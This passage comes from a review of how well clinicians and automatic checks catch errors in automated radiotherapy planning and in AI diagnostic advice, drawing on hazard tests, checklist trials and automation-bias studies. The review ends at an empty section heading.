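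The dose figures did not reveal the errors either, because every plan met its goals on the software's own target outline. A reviewer would have had to draw the correct outlines to find the shortfall.

Two of the five physicists skipped checking margins, but with so small a sample, that result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 77%. Court and colleagues note that the proportion who checked is similar to that in a large survey of physicists in the United States and Canada, which makes the result more believable. They did not test whether physicians or therapists would have caught the errors.

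Real clinics may also have more wrong margins than they record. At the institution that Riegel and colleagues studied, staff review contours at a daily meeting before planning starts, and they reported very few wrong contours or margins in two years. The researchers think staff corrected most of these errors at the meeting without reporting them, but Court's results suggest that some may have gone unnoticed.

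### Three approval steps

A clinic can also ask people to approve the software's inputs before it makes a plan. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested three such approval steps in the Radiation Planning Assistant. They planted only errors that had happened before. Participants watched a training video and worked through the cases in a video call, believing they were evaluating how easy the software was to use.

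In the first step, four trainee radiation oncologists compared ten order forms with the patients' prescriptions. One form had the wrong dose and another had the wrong groups of lymph nodes for a head and neck cancer. All four trainees caught the wrong dose, but two missed the wrong lymph nodes, for an overall detection rate of 75%. The trainees complained about the form's dense list of information. The developers separated the lymph nodes by side of the body, and five new trainees then caught both errors.

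The new form is probably better, and all five new trainees preferred it. But the improvement from two out of four to five out of five could easily be luck. If the form made no difference, both misses would fall in the first group of four about one time in six.

In the second step, five radiation therapists reviewed 15 CT scans, three of which had errors. One scan cut off part of the patient, one had a misplaced isocentre, and one had a misplaced point that sets the edge of the treatment area. Four therapists caught all three. The fifth named every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted and approved all 15 scans.

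The paper counts this therapist as catching 33% of the errors, which gives a mean of 87% in its table, but its abstract reports 83%. The five therapists recognised all 15 errors but stopped the scan for only 12, so the detection rate is 100% if recognising the error is enough and 80% if the therapist must also stop the scan. The 80% figure matters more for patients, since the software would have made a plan from every approved scan.

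In the third step, four physicists reviewed contours for approval. According to the abstract, they detected none of the errors, but the first physicist caught one of two. The researchers then found a bug that stopped the software from reporting edits to contours with deleted slices. They fixed it and restarted the test with five plans and one error, a cervical cancer target with ten slices missing. The other three physicists all missed it, although the software was supposed to warn them about large edits.

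The physicists had to upload a file and match structure names before reviewing the contours, and many saw the step as a way to move the plan forward. They also considered target contours the physician's responsibility and were uncomfortable questioning them. The contours came in a long PDF instead of the planning software they were used to. The developers decided not to rely on this step to catch contouring errors. That seems right, even though zero detections in three is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 56%.

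Reviewers' confidence ratings would not have revealed these problems. The physicists' ratings averaged 4 out of 5, and the therapist who approved the faulty scans gave the maximum of 5.

### What a checklist adds

Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) tested whether a checklist helps reviewers catch errors in automated radiotherapy plans (*Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans*). Eight experienced physicists each reviewed ten plans, five of which had errors, such as treatment of the wrong side of the body. Two weeks later, they reviewed ten other plans with similar errors, using a 90-item checklist. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it, a statistically significant difference.

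However, everyone used the checklist in the second round, after practising on the first ten plans, so the test can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of practice.

The researchers avoided this problem in a second study by randomly assigning senior physics trainees to work with or without a checklist. The researchers had also cut the list to 18 items because most of the physicists found it too long. Eight trainees without the list caught 21 of 40 errors (53%), and six with it caught 21 of 30 (70%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

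The groups were unequal because some trainees in the checklist group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The paper also gives a mean of 2.9 errors caught per trainee without the list, but 21 errors among eight trainees is a mean of 2.6. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a checklist helps, but the size of the benefit is still very uncertain.

The checklist helped most with errors that physicists often overlooked, such as a dose scaled too high or too low. They caught 25% of these without the checklist and 75% with it. When the target did not match the prescription, no trainee caught the error without the checklist, and only one of six did with it. The trainees may not have known what the correct target looked like, and they could not learn that from a reminder to check it.

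A checklist might have prompted the two physicists in Court's test who never looked at margins to check them. It would have helped the other three less, because they looked but could not tell whether the margins were correct. The checklist studies included no wrong margins, and their published results do not include a count of false alarms.

Nealon and colleagues argue that detection with the checklist was better than in earlier research, citing Ford's 63%. The comparison is invalid because Ford's figure measures what a review could have detected, not what reviewers caught. The 67% from the mock charts is a closer comparison, but those charts contained different errors.

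### Measured misses and assumed scores

Hazard tests can also check the detectability scores that teams assign in risk analyses. The Radiation Planning Assistant's developers used a scale on which a 2 means that about 0.2% of errors go undetected, a 3 means 0.5%, a 5 means 2%, an 8 means 15% and a 10 means more than 20%. The table compares the scores for six of the planted errors with the results of the three approval steps.

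| Planted error | Assumed score | Implied share undetected | Reviewers who let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lymph nodes on the order form | 2 | 0.2% | 2 of 4, then 0 of 5 with the new form |
| Wrong prescription on the order form | 3 | 0.5% | 0 of 9 |
| Misplaced isocentre | 3 | 0.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Misplaced treatment edge | 5 | 2% | 1 of 5 |
| Scan that cuts off part of the patient | 8 | 15% | 1 of 5 |
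| Missing contour slices | 5 | 2% | 3 of 3 after the restart |

The scores for the lymph nodes and the missing slices look far too optimistic. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because a detectability score covers all the checks up to the end of treatment and each of these tests covered only one. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, offer a way to allow for this. If n independent checks each catch a share c of the errors, the share that gets past all of them is

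(1 − c)ⁿ

If each check catches 67% of errors, as in the mock charts, and the checks are independent, one check misses 33% of errors, three miss 3.6% and four miss 1.2%. A single check corresponds to a score of 10, and a score of 5 would require about four checks.

Kim and colleagues also estimated c from their own clinic's records, since physicists there check each plan before treatment and again during the first week. If the two checks are equally good, the first catches N₁ = cN of the N errors that occur, and the second catches N₂ = c(N − N₁) of those that remain. It follows that

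c = 1 − N₂/N₁

In 2,358 checks, the first review caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two. This gives a catch rate per review of c = 1 − 2/8 = 75%, so about 6% of such errors would get past both reviews. An expert panel had estimated 2%. The clinic's estimate is based on only ten errors, and Kim and colleagues do not regard the two figures as inconsistent.

This method works poorly for silent failures. Suppose half of a clinic's wrong margins are obvious and half can't be detected without the order form. The first review catches all the obvious ones and the second finds nothing more, so the formula gives a detection rate of 100%, although half the errors reach patients. A hazard test would reveal the problem, because the researchers know how many errors they planted.

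### How planted errors differ from real ones

Errors are much more common in hazard tests than in most clinics. Half of the plans in the checklist studies contained an error, and a fifth of the plans in Court's test had a wrong margin. *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to generate an initial plan check checklist* reports 210 errors in about 5,000 second checks, or roughly 4%. Dose calculation errors at Kim's clinic affected about 0.5% of plans.

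The real error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool in external beam radiotherapy* (2026) found at least one error in about 25% of charts before the physics check. The figure rose to about 55% after the developers also counted mistakes in the imaging schedule. Serious errors are rarer, and a physicist may review several plans before finding a significant problem, according to the AAPM (2024).

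The experiments with luggage images showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so reviewers may do worse in routine work, where errors are rarer than in these tests. None of the tests varied how often errors occurred, so they can't show how much worse.

Other features of the tests may have made reviewers look worse than they are. The physicists in Court's study could not see the order form, where a wrong margin would have been easy to spot, and were not allowed to discuss their findings with colleagues. The physicists who overlooked the missing slices were using an unfamiliar interface for a task they considered someone else's. Reviewers also know that no patient will be harmed if they miss something in a test.

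The choice of planted errors probably affects the results more than any of this. Reviewers of the mock charts would have caught about 92% of the errors if every error had been a mismatch between the planned and prescribed doses, and none if every error had been a wrong CT scan. So a clinic can't assume that reviewers who catch wrong prescriptions will also catch wrong margins.

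## What clinicians do with wrong advice from a machine

Many experiments in diagnosis, prescribing and image reading compare clinicians who get wrong advice with clinicians who get correct advice or none, so they show whether clinicians would have done better without the machine. Tests of plan review count the errors that reviewers miss, but rarely include this comparison.

### Wrong diagnoses from language models

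In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A random half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

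The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Only half of the cases in the flawed-advice group came with wrong advice, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. But no group worked without access to advice. The difference therefore includes both physicians who were misled by wrong advice and physicians who would have failed the case alone and missed out on correct advice.

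Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured physicians' accuracy before and after they saw a machine's advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and could change their own. CORA is a language-model system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

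None of CORA's errors were planted. Physicians started with the correct answer in 48 decisions where CORA was wrong, and they gave it up in 17 of them (35%).

A trial of software for diagnosing lung tissue shows why the clinician's unaided diagnosis matters. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the software's help. The software was wrong in 120 of these, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong one in 93. Those 93 matches overstate deference to the software, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without it. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a right diagnosis to the software's wrong one. Still, at most 39 of the 120 cases (120 minus the 81) can have started from a correct diagnosis, so the pathologists abandoned at least three in ten of the correct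 diagnoses that the software contradicted.

People and software often find the same cases difficult, so agreement with a wrong machine is poor evidence of automation bias by itself. Researchers can remove this overlap by planting errors in cases that most physicians would get right. The wrong advice can then turn more correct judgements into incorrect ones than the software's natural errors could.

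### False marks and the reader's experience

A false mark on a scan can lead to a commission error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial program's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark.

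The best-known older experiment is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the results of both studies by experience, which each study defined differently.

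| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Normal arteries rated certainly normal without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it fully protected readers only in the aneurysm study, which had just three radiologists at each level. The mammography study had no readings without suggestions, so the experts' drop from 82.3% to 45.5% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions compared with working alone. The tasks also differed, in that an expert can examine a marked artery and see that it is a normal loop, whereas experts can more easily disagree about neighbouring grades on a scale of suspicion.

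The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study raised more false alarms because they trusted the program. They recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of the 30 false marks, compared with 9 when they saw the same arteries unmarked. But they also found every aneurysm with the program's help and only 69% without it. Following up a false mark doesn't always mean the reader believed it, since two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up marks for legal reasons even if they doubted them.

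Radiologists can also be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues' *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists gave the second opinion on mammograms from 220 women after a radiologist or an AI program had read them. The odds that the second reader would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the program. This mostly helped correct false alarms. The second readers also dismissed 13 of the program's correct marks, and final accuracy was lower with the program as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms than a radiologist did.

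### When the machine marks nothing

Researchers have studied commission errors more than omission errors, especially in recent trials, most of which planted a wrong answer or a false mark. Much of the evidence on omission errors comes from older studies of prescribing and breast screening.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested both kinds of error in the same people. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe a list of drugs for each of nine invented patients. One drug on each list was clearly dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the prescribing software gave a correct alert for that drug. For three others, it gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. For the remaining three, the students knew that no software was checking, and the researchers advised them to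 use the drug reference.

| Software | Students who missed the dangerous drug | Students who withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Missing and false alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

In both the first and last rows, no alert appeared for the dangerous drug. The students missed it far more often when they thought the software was checking, so they apparently took the absence of an alert as a sign that the drug was safe. The false alert on the same list may have contributed, since students who had just dealt with one problem may have stopped looking for another. The experiment can't separate these two influences. More complex cases and interruptions made no clear difference to automation bias.

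An earlier study of mammography found similar results. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) compared how 20 readers with a computer's marks and 19 readers without them read a set of 60 cases. The computer's output was wrong for half of the cancers, and the readers who had it found a smaller share of the cancers than those who did not. *The message matters*, a later study of how such aids present their results, summarises several experiments in which people missed more cancers when an aid failed to mark them than when they had no aid.

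It can be reasonable to find silence reassuring. Suppose that 1% of women screened have cancer and that an aid marks 90% of the cancers and wrongly marks 10% of the healthy women. If it marks nothing, the probability of cancer is

(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.1%

When the aid marks nothing, the probability of cancer falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900, so a reader who relaxes a little is using real information. But that reader also looks less carefully at the few images where the aid has missed a cancer, and those cancers may be the subtle ones that need the closest look.

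How reassuring it should be when an aid marks nothing depends mainly on how many cancers the aid misses. Its false-alarm rate hardly matters. If the aid wrongly marked 30% of healthy women instead of 10%, the probability of cancer when it marked nothing would still be only about 1 in 700. The radiologists in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* considered the false-alarm rate when an aid reported cancer but not when it reported none, which is close to correct. They still need the miss rate, and users often guess it. Many of the readers in the aneurysm study assumed that the maker had tuned the program to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

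Second readers also correct first readers' misses less often than their false alarms. In Sossavi's study, second readers removed 193 of the 394 false alarms raised by first readers (49%) but found 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed (38%). These counts combine human and AI first readers. A false alarm gives the second reader a place to look, while a missed cancer could be anywhere in the image.

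### Explanations, citations and warnings

An explanation should let a clinician see where the machine went wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and images. One group worked without GPT-4. The others received its diagnosis by itself, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

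Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The improvements with the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but their results for wrong diagnoses give little support to that. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists' answer matched the model's in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. With the list, their answer matched the wrong first entry in 80% of cases.

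GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). The advantage of the reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases where the format could matter most. The reasoning probably made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice, which is useful but different from helping them catch errors.

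Citations seem to have a similar effect, but do more harm when the advice is wrong. When physicians in Chanda's study judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they judged that none did. When CORA was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions where they saw support for its advice and in 2 of 25 where they saw none. A passage can be about the right disease without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice when this was the case.

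These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. The physicians rated each cited passage after seeing CORA's answer, so they may have rated a passage higher because they already found the answer convincing.

One recent warning did improve physicians' performance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

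The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped. The ratings came from three other language models, so they were more like a second opinion than a reminder to be careful. They may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. Other models are unlikely to make the same error that a researcher wrote into the advice, but a misleading case may well lead several models to the same error.

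General warnings have worked less well. Lyell and colleagues told every student that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, but most students still followed the wrong alerts. The study had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but clearly not enough. Their review of earlier attempts to reduce automation bias, including prompts to verify and training about the bias, found little success. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

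When clinicians see the advice may matter more than how it is worded. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports experiments in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement, particularly when it came with an explanation. The aneurysm readers had instructions to look at the program's marks first, which may have increased its influence. The dermatology physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, but still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that it contradicted.

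Second readers in Sossavi's study also seemed to correct more errors when they were told whether a person or a program had read the images first. The paper reports that they corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. But its table of outcomes contains only 213 corrections in 1,760 readings, or 12%, which is lower than both figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

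### When an aid helps overall

An aid can reduce the total number of errors while making people worse at catching the ones it misses. Numbers from the prescribing experiment can illustrate this in a hypothetical case where software gives an alert for 900 of 1,000 dangerous prescriptions and misses the other 100.

Without the software, the students would miss 491 of the 1,000 errors (49.1%). With it, they would miss 75 of the 900 that trigger an alert (8.3%) and 78 of the 100 that don't (77.8%), for a total of 153. But without the software they would have missed only 49 of those last 100, so 29 more patients in that group would receive a dangerous drug because the students used the software. The 78 missed errors that triggered no alert are silent failures of the software, and they make up more than half of the 153 that remain.

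The same calculation gives a break-even point. Let a be the share of errors that people miss alone, c the share they miss when the aid points the error out, s the share they miss when it does not, and m the share of errors that the aid fails to point out. The aid reduces missed errors overall if

(1 − m) × c + m × s < a, or m < (a − c) ÷ (s − c)

For the students this is (49.1 − 8.3) ÷ (77.8 − 8.3), or 59%, so software that missed a larger share of dangerous prescriptions would do more harm than good. The value of s might well rise if failures became rarer and people checked less, but the software in the example would still help. Even if the students caught none of the 100 errors that triggered no alert, they would miss 175 in total, far fewer than 491.

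Experts have less to gain from the software. Suppose, using invented figures, that an experienced prescriber misses 10% of errors alone, 5% with an alert and 30% when the software stays silent. The software then helps this prescriber only if it misses fewer than 20% of errors. Software that missed a quarter of them would help the students but harm this prescriber. There is some evidence of this pattern in breast screening. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer marks. The original study had found no significant average effect. In the reanalysis, the marks helped the weaker readers, but the six best readers' detection rate for the 15 relatively difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower with the marks. The analysis was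 exploratory, so it only suggests that the marks hinder good readers.

The example also leaves out false alerts. In the experiment, a false alert raised the share of students who withheld a safe drug by 57 percentage points. At that rate, about 590 false alerts would lead students to withhold about 338 more safe drugs, which matches the number of dangerous drugs the software stops. Withholding a necessary drug may be more or less harmful than giving a dangerous one, so a hospital has to weigh the harm of each error as well as count the errors.

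How much clinicians gain from a language model's correct advice varies from study to study. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that one randomised trial found no significant improvement in physicians' diagnostic reasoning when they had access to GPT-4, while later trials found improvements in treatment decisions and diagnosis. It summarises the wider research as showing that assisted clinicians do better on average on several diagnostic measures, but with substantial risks of bias in the studies and in which results get published.

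### Error rates in experiments and in live care

Wrong advice is much more common in most of these experiments than it should be in a hospital. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for the physicians in Qazi's study who received flawed advice, half of the scans in the aneurysm study and 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's study. In the lung pathology trial, where the errors occurred naturally, the software was wrong in 2.3% of readings. As with the tests of plan review, clinicians may therefore do worse in routine work than in the experiments.

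Other features of the experiments could exaggerate the problem. Most participants judged written cases or archived images, knew that no patient would suffer, and could not examine the patient, wait for another test or ask a colleague. The prescribing study used students, who had little experience with such software. Newer language models will probably make fewer errors than GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so clinicians would receive wrong advice less often, but they might be just as likely to follow it when they do.

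Evidence from real patient care is scarce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots. These figures don't show how often clinicians would have made the same mistake without the computer.

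*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. Patients in some groups used the chatbot before they saw a specialist. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. These results are evidence against wholesale copying. But a comparison of average notes would not detect a physician who occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion, and the trial did not deliberately introduce wrong suggestions to see whether physicians would accept them.

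## Automatic checks on each patient's result

Reviewers miss errors and clinicians often accept wrong advice, so hospitals also use software to check a result before anyone approves it. An automatic check compares the result with a reference, such as a second calculation or values from earlier patients, and flags the case if they differ too much. The check can't detect an error that affects both sides of the comparison equally. The table shows how this limitation applies to six kinds of check in radiotherapy.

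| Check | What it compares | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second algorithm | Two programs' answers to the same task | A failure of one program | A misplaced marker that misleads both |
| Expected range | The patient's anatomy and the plan's settings with earlier cases | Unusual anatomy, extreme settings | A wrong value that is normal for other patients |
| Independent dose calculation | Two calculations of the dose from the same beams | Calculation errors, faulty beam data in one program | A wrong prescription, contour or margin |
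| Contour-quality model | An outline with a second outline or with a learned pattern | Missing slices, strange shapes | A plausible outline of the wrong target |
| Rule-based plan checker | The plan with the prescription and written rules | Mismatched doses, inconsistent entries | Errors for which nobody has written a rule |
| Measurement during treatment | The radiation behind the patient with the expected amount | Wrong position, changed anatomy, machine faults | A wrong prescription or margin in the plan |

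Suppose a user enters 66 gray instead of 60. The planning software designs beams that deliver 66 gray, the second program calculates the dose from the same beams and also gets 66, and the plan passes.

### Two ways to find the isocentre

The Radiation Planning Assistant looks for the isocentre in two ways. *Fully Automatic Treatment Planning for External-Beam Radiation Therapy* (Kisling, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the main method, which searches a narrow band around the outline of the body for bright objects, discards those with the wrong size, location or arrangement, and calculates the isocentre from the three markers that remain. On 150 scans, the calculated isocentre was on average 1.1 mm, and at most 2.9 mm, from the point a person had chosen. The second method looks for bright objects that form a triangle. Kisling and colleagues use it only to flag disagreements with the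 first.

The system also has paired algorithms for the body outline, the beam openings and many organs. The two algorithms in each pair have different designs because independent approaches are "unlikely to fail in the same way" (Court, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access*). Targets have only one algorithm because, according to the developers, differences between target outlines probably reflect different treatment philosophies rather than errors. That is reasonable, but it means that software does not cross-check the contours that most influence the plan.

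The checking algorithm can also be worse than the main one. Physicians reviewing outlines of the rectum would have used 85% of the main algorithm's outlines without changes, but only 40% of the checking algorithm's. When the two disagree, therefore, the check may often be wrong and the plan fine.

### When both checks miss the same fault

Let m₁ be the probability that one check misses a fault, and m₂ the probability that another check misses it. If the misses are independent, the probability that both checks miss the fault is

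m₁ × m₂

If they are not independent, it is

m₁ × P(second check misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. But if the second check misses 60% of the faults that the first misses, 6% get past both. Testing each check separately would not reveal this, because the second may still miss only 10% of all faults. Developers have to run both checks on the same faulty cases to measure how many faults get past both.

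The same stray wire can mislead both isocentre methods. Both also rely on staff to place the markers correctly, and if a marker is misplaced, they may give the same wrong isocentre.

For the lens of the eye, Court and colleagues report that physicians found 11% of each algorithm's outlines unacceptable even with minor edits. If these failures were independent, both outlines would be unacceptable in about 1.2% of cases (0.11 × 0.11), but if both algorithms failed on the same patients, the figure would be 11%. Comparing the two outlines could still flag some of these cases, since two bad outlines can differ from each other.

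### Calculating the dose again

In an independent dose calculation, a second program uses its own algorithm to calculate the dose from the scan, the contours and the beam settings. *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation for head and neck treatment* (Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 sound plans and 30 altered ones. The alterations included the wrong tissue density, the wrong type of beam and small errors in the planning software's description of the beam. Every alteration changed at least one important dose value by 2% or more.

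They compared the two calculations and flagged a plan if any dose value for a target differed by more than about 1.5%. They also compared them using gamma analysis, which counts the points where two dose maps agree, allowing for small differences in dose and position. Finally, they tested the older method of delivering the plan to a measuring device that stands in for the patient.

| Check | Altered plans missed | Sound plans flagged |
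|---|---|---|
| Second calculation, target doses | 4 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Second calculation, gamma analysis | 16 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Measuring device | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The same second calculation missed either 4 or 16 altered plans, depending on how the researchers compared the doses. These results probably make the checks look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose the flagging thresholds using the same 60 plans. When they altered seven new plans, the target-dose comparison missed one, gamma analysis missed five and the measuring device missed three.

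The checks partly compensate for each other. The measuring device missed errors in tissue density because it takes the place of the patient's body, but the target-dose comparison caught all of them. The comparison missed four plans, all with errors in the description of the beam, and the measuring device also missed some plans with errors of this kind. If the misses were independent, about one of the 30 altered plans would get past both checks (30 × 4/30 × 7/30 = 0.9). Because both checks miss some beam errors, as many as four could.

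In *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement‐based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, Kry, Glenn and colleagues (2019) made a larger comparison, using an audit in which hospitals irradiated a model of a head and neck and the auditors measured the dose. Of 337 models, 18 failed the audit. Recalculating the dose had flagged 72% of the failures (13 of 18), and the hospitals' own measurements had flagged 6% (1 of 18). The auditors used generic beam data for the recalculation instead of each hospital's own, and this independence may explain part of the advantage. Kry and colleagues acknowledge that neither method detected modest errors well.

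A hospital can lose that independence without noticing if both programs rely on the same beam measurements. Wegener and colleagues gave the maker of their second program the measurements it needed to describe the beam, and they advise hospitals to collect these separately from those for the planning software. If shared measurements are faulty, the two programs will agree on the wrong dose. Such faults do occur. *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* cites research in which calculation errors affected 68% of the models that failed such audits and 17% of those that passed.

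### Measuring the dose during treatment

Checks before treatment can't reveal that a patient has lost weight, is lying in the wrong position or is about to receive someone else's plan. An imaging panel behind the patient can reveal some of these problems by measuring the radiation that passes through the patient. Software then compares the image with a prediction from the plan or with the image from the first session. Comparing with the first session misses any error that was already present then and is repeated in later sessions.

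*A quantification of the effectiveness of EPID dosimetry and software‐based plan verification* (Bojechko, Phillps and colleagues, 2015) analysed 343 potentially serious incidents reported at one clinic. About two thirds involved external photon beams, the usual kind of radiotherapy. Measurements with the panel before treatment could have detected only 6% of these, because most were errors in positioning the patient. Measurements during the first session could have detected 74%. All the checks in the study combined, including software that checks the plan, could have detected 91%. Like the 97% for combined human checks, these figures include errors that a check could have revealed but staff might not have noticed.

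Someone also has to interpret the measurements. *Evaluation of interfraction setup variations for postmastectomy radiation therapy* describes 1,190 measurements made during breast cancer treatment. Staff had to discard about 15% of them, mostly because the panel was in the wrong position or not synchronized with the beam. Of the rest, 6.3% were out of tolerance. *Evaluating the Implementation of fan-beam CT-guided online adaptive re-planning*, a study of cervical cancer treatment, traced some low readings to gas in the bowel. Others came from a scan that covered too little of one patient's body, which staff corrected after four sessions. A measurement during treatment can therefore reveal a planning problem, but only after the patient has received some of the radiation.

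### Unusual values and doubtful contours

Some checks compare a patient with earlier patients. *Pro-active risk analysis of an in-house developed deep learning based autoplanning tool* (Vandewinckele, Benazzouz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an automatic report for each breast cancer treatment plan that a Leuven hospital's software makes. The report shows whether the size, density and position of the patient's organs and targets are within the range of the 101 patients whose plans the software learned from, and compares the beam settings with those of 47 other patients. It also flags a case if the software takes unusually long to put the patient's name back on the anonymised data, which could mean that it has mixed up two patients.

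An unusual value is not necessarily an error. If a new patient resembles the 101 earlier ones, a given measurement has a 2 in 102 chance, or about 2%, of falling outside their range. With dozens of measurements, many ordinary patients will have at least one outside the range.

Contours are harder to check because they often have no exact correct answer. *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning*, a review from September 2026, distinguishes programs that judge a single set of contours from programs that compare several. It reports that physicians and dosimetrists (the staff who plan the treatment) still do much of the checking, because a contour with an acceptable shape may not be clinically acceptable.

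Showing staff where the software's output is uncertain can help them review it. Developers can, for instance, train several versions of a contouring model and mark where their outlines differ. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, from January 2026, applies uncertainty estimates to adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff have to review new contours quickly. It notes that contouring models often lack reliable measures of confidence, which makes it hard to know when to trust them. But versions trained on the same scans can make the same mistake, and their agreement can then make a wrong outline look reliable.

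Checks can also take the radiation dose into account. A small error in the outline of the optic nerve matters much more when the nerve is beside the tumour than when it is far away. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review*, from December 2025, uses predicted doses to make the review of automated brain contours more efficient. However, a predicted dose that is too low might lead reviewers to skip a contour they should have checked.

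Clinics also have to decide how large a difference should trigger a flag. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* (2025) calls for checks on each patient's contours but notes that acceptance criteria are lacking. A clinic will probably have to set its own thresholds using contours with known errors.

### What a plan checker achieved at Stanford

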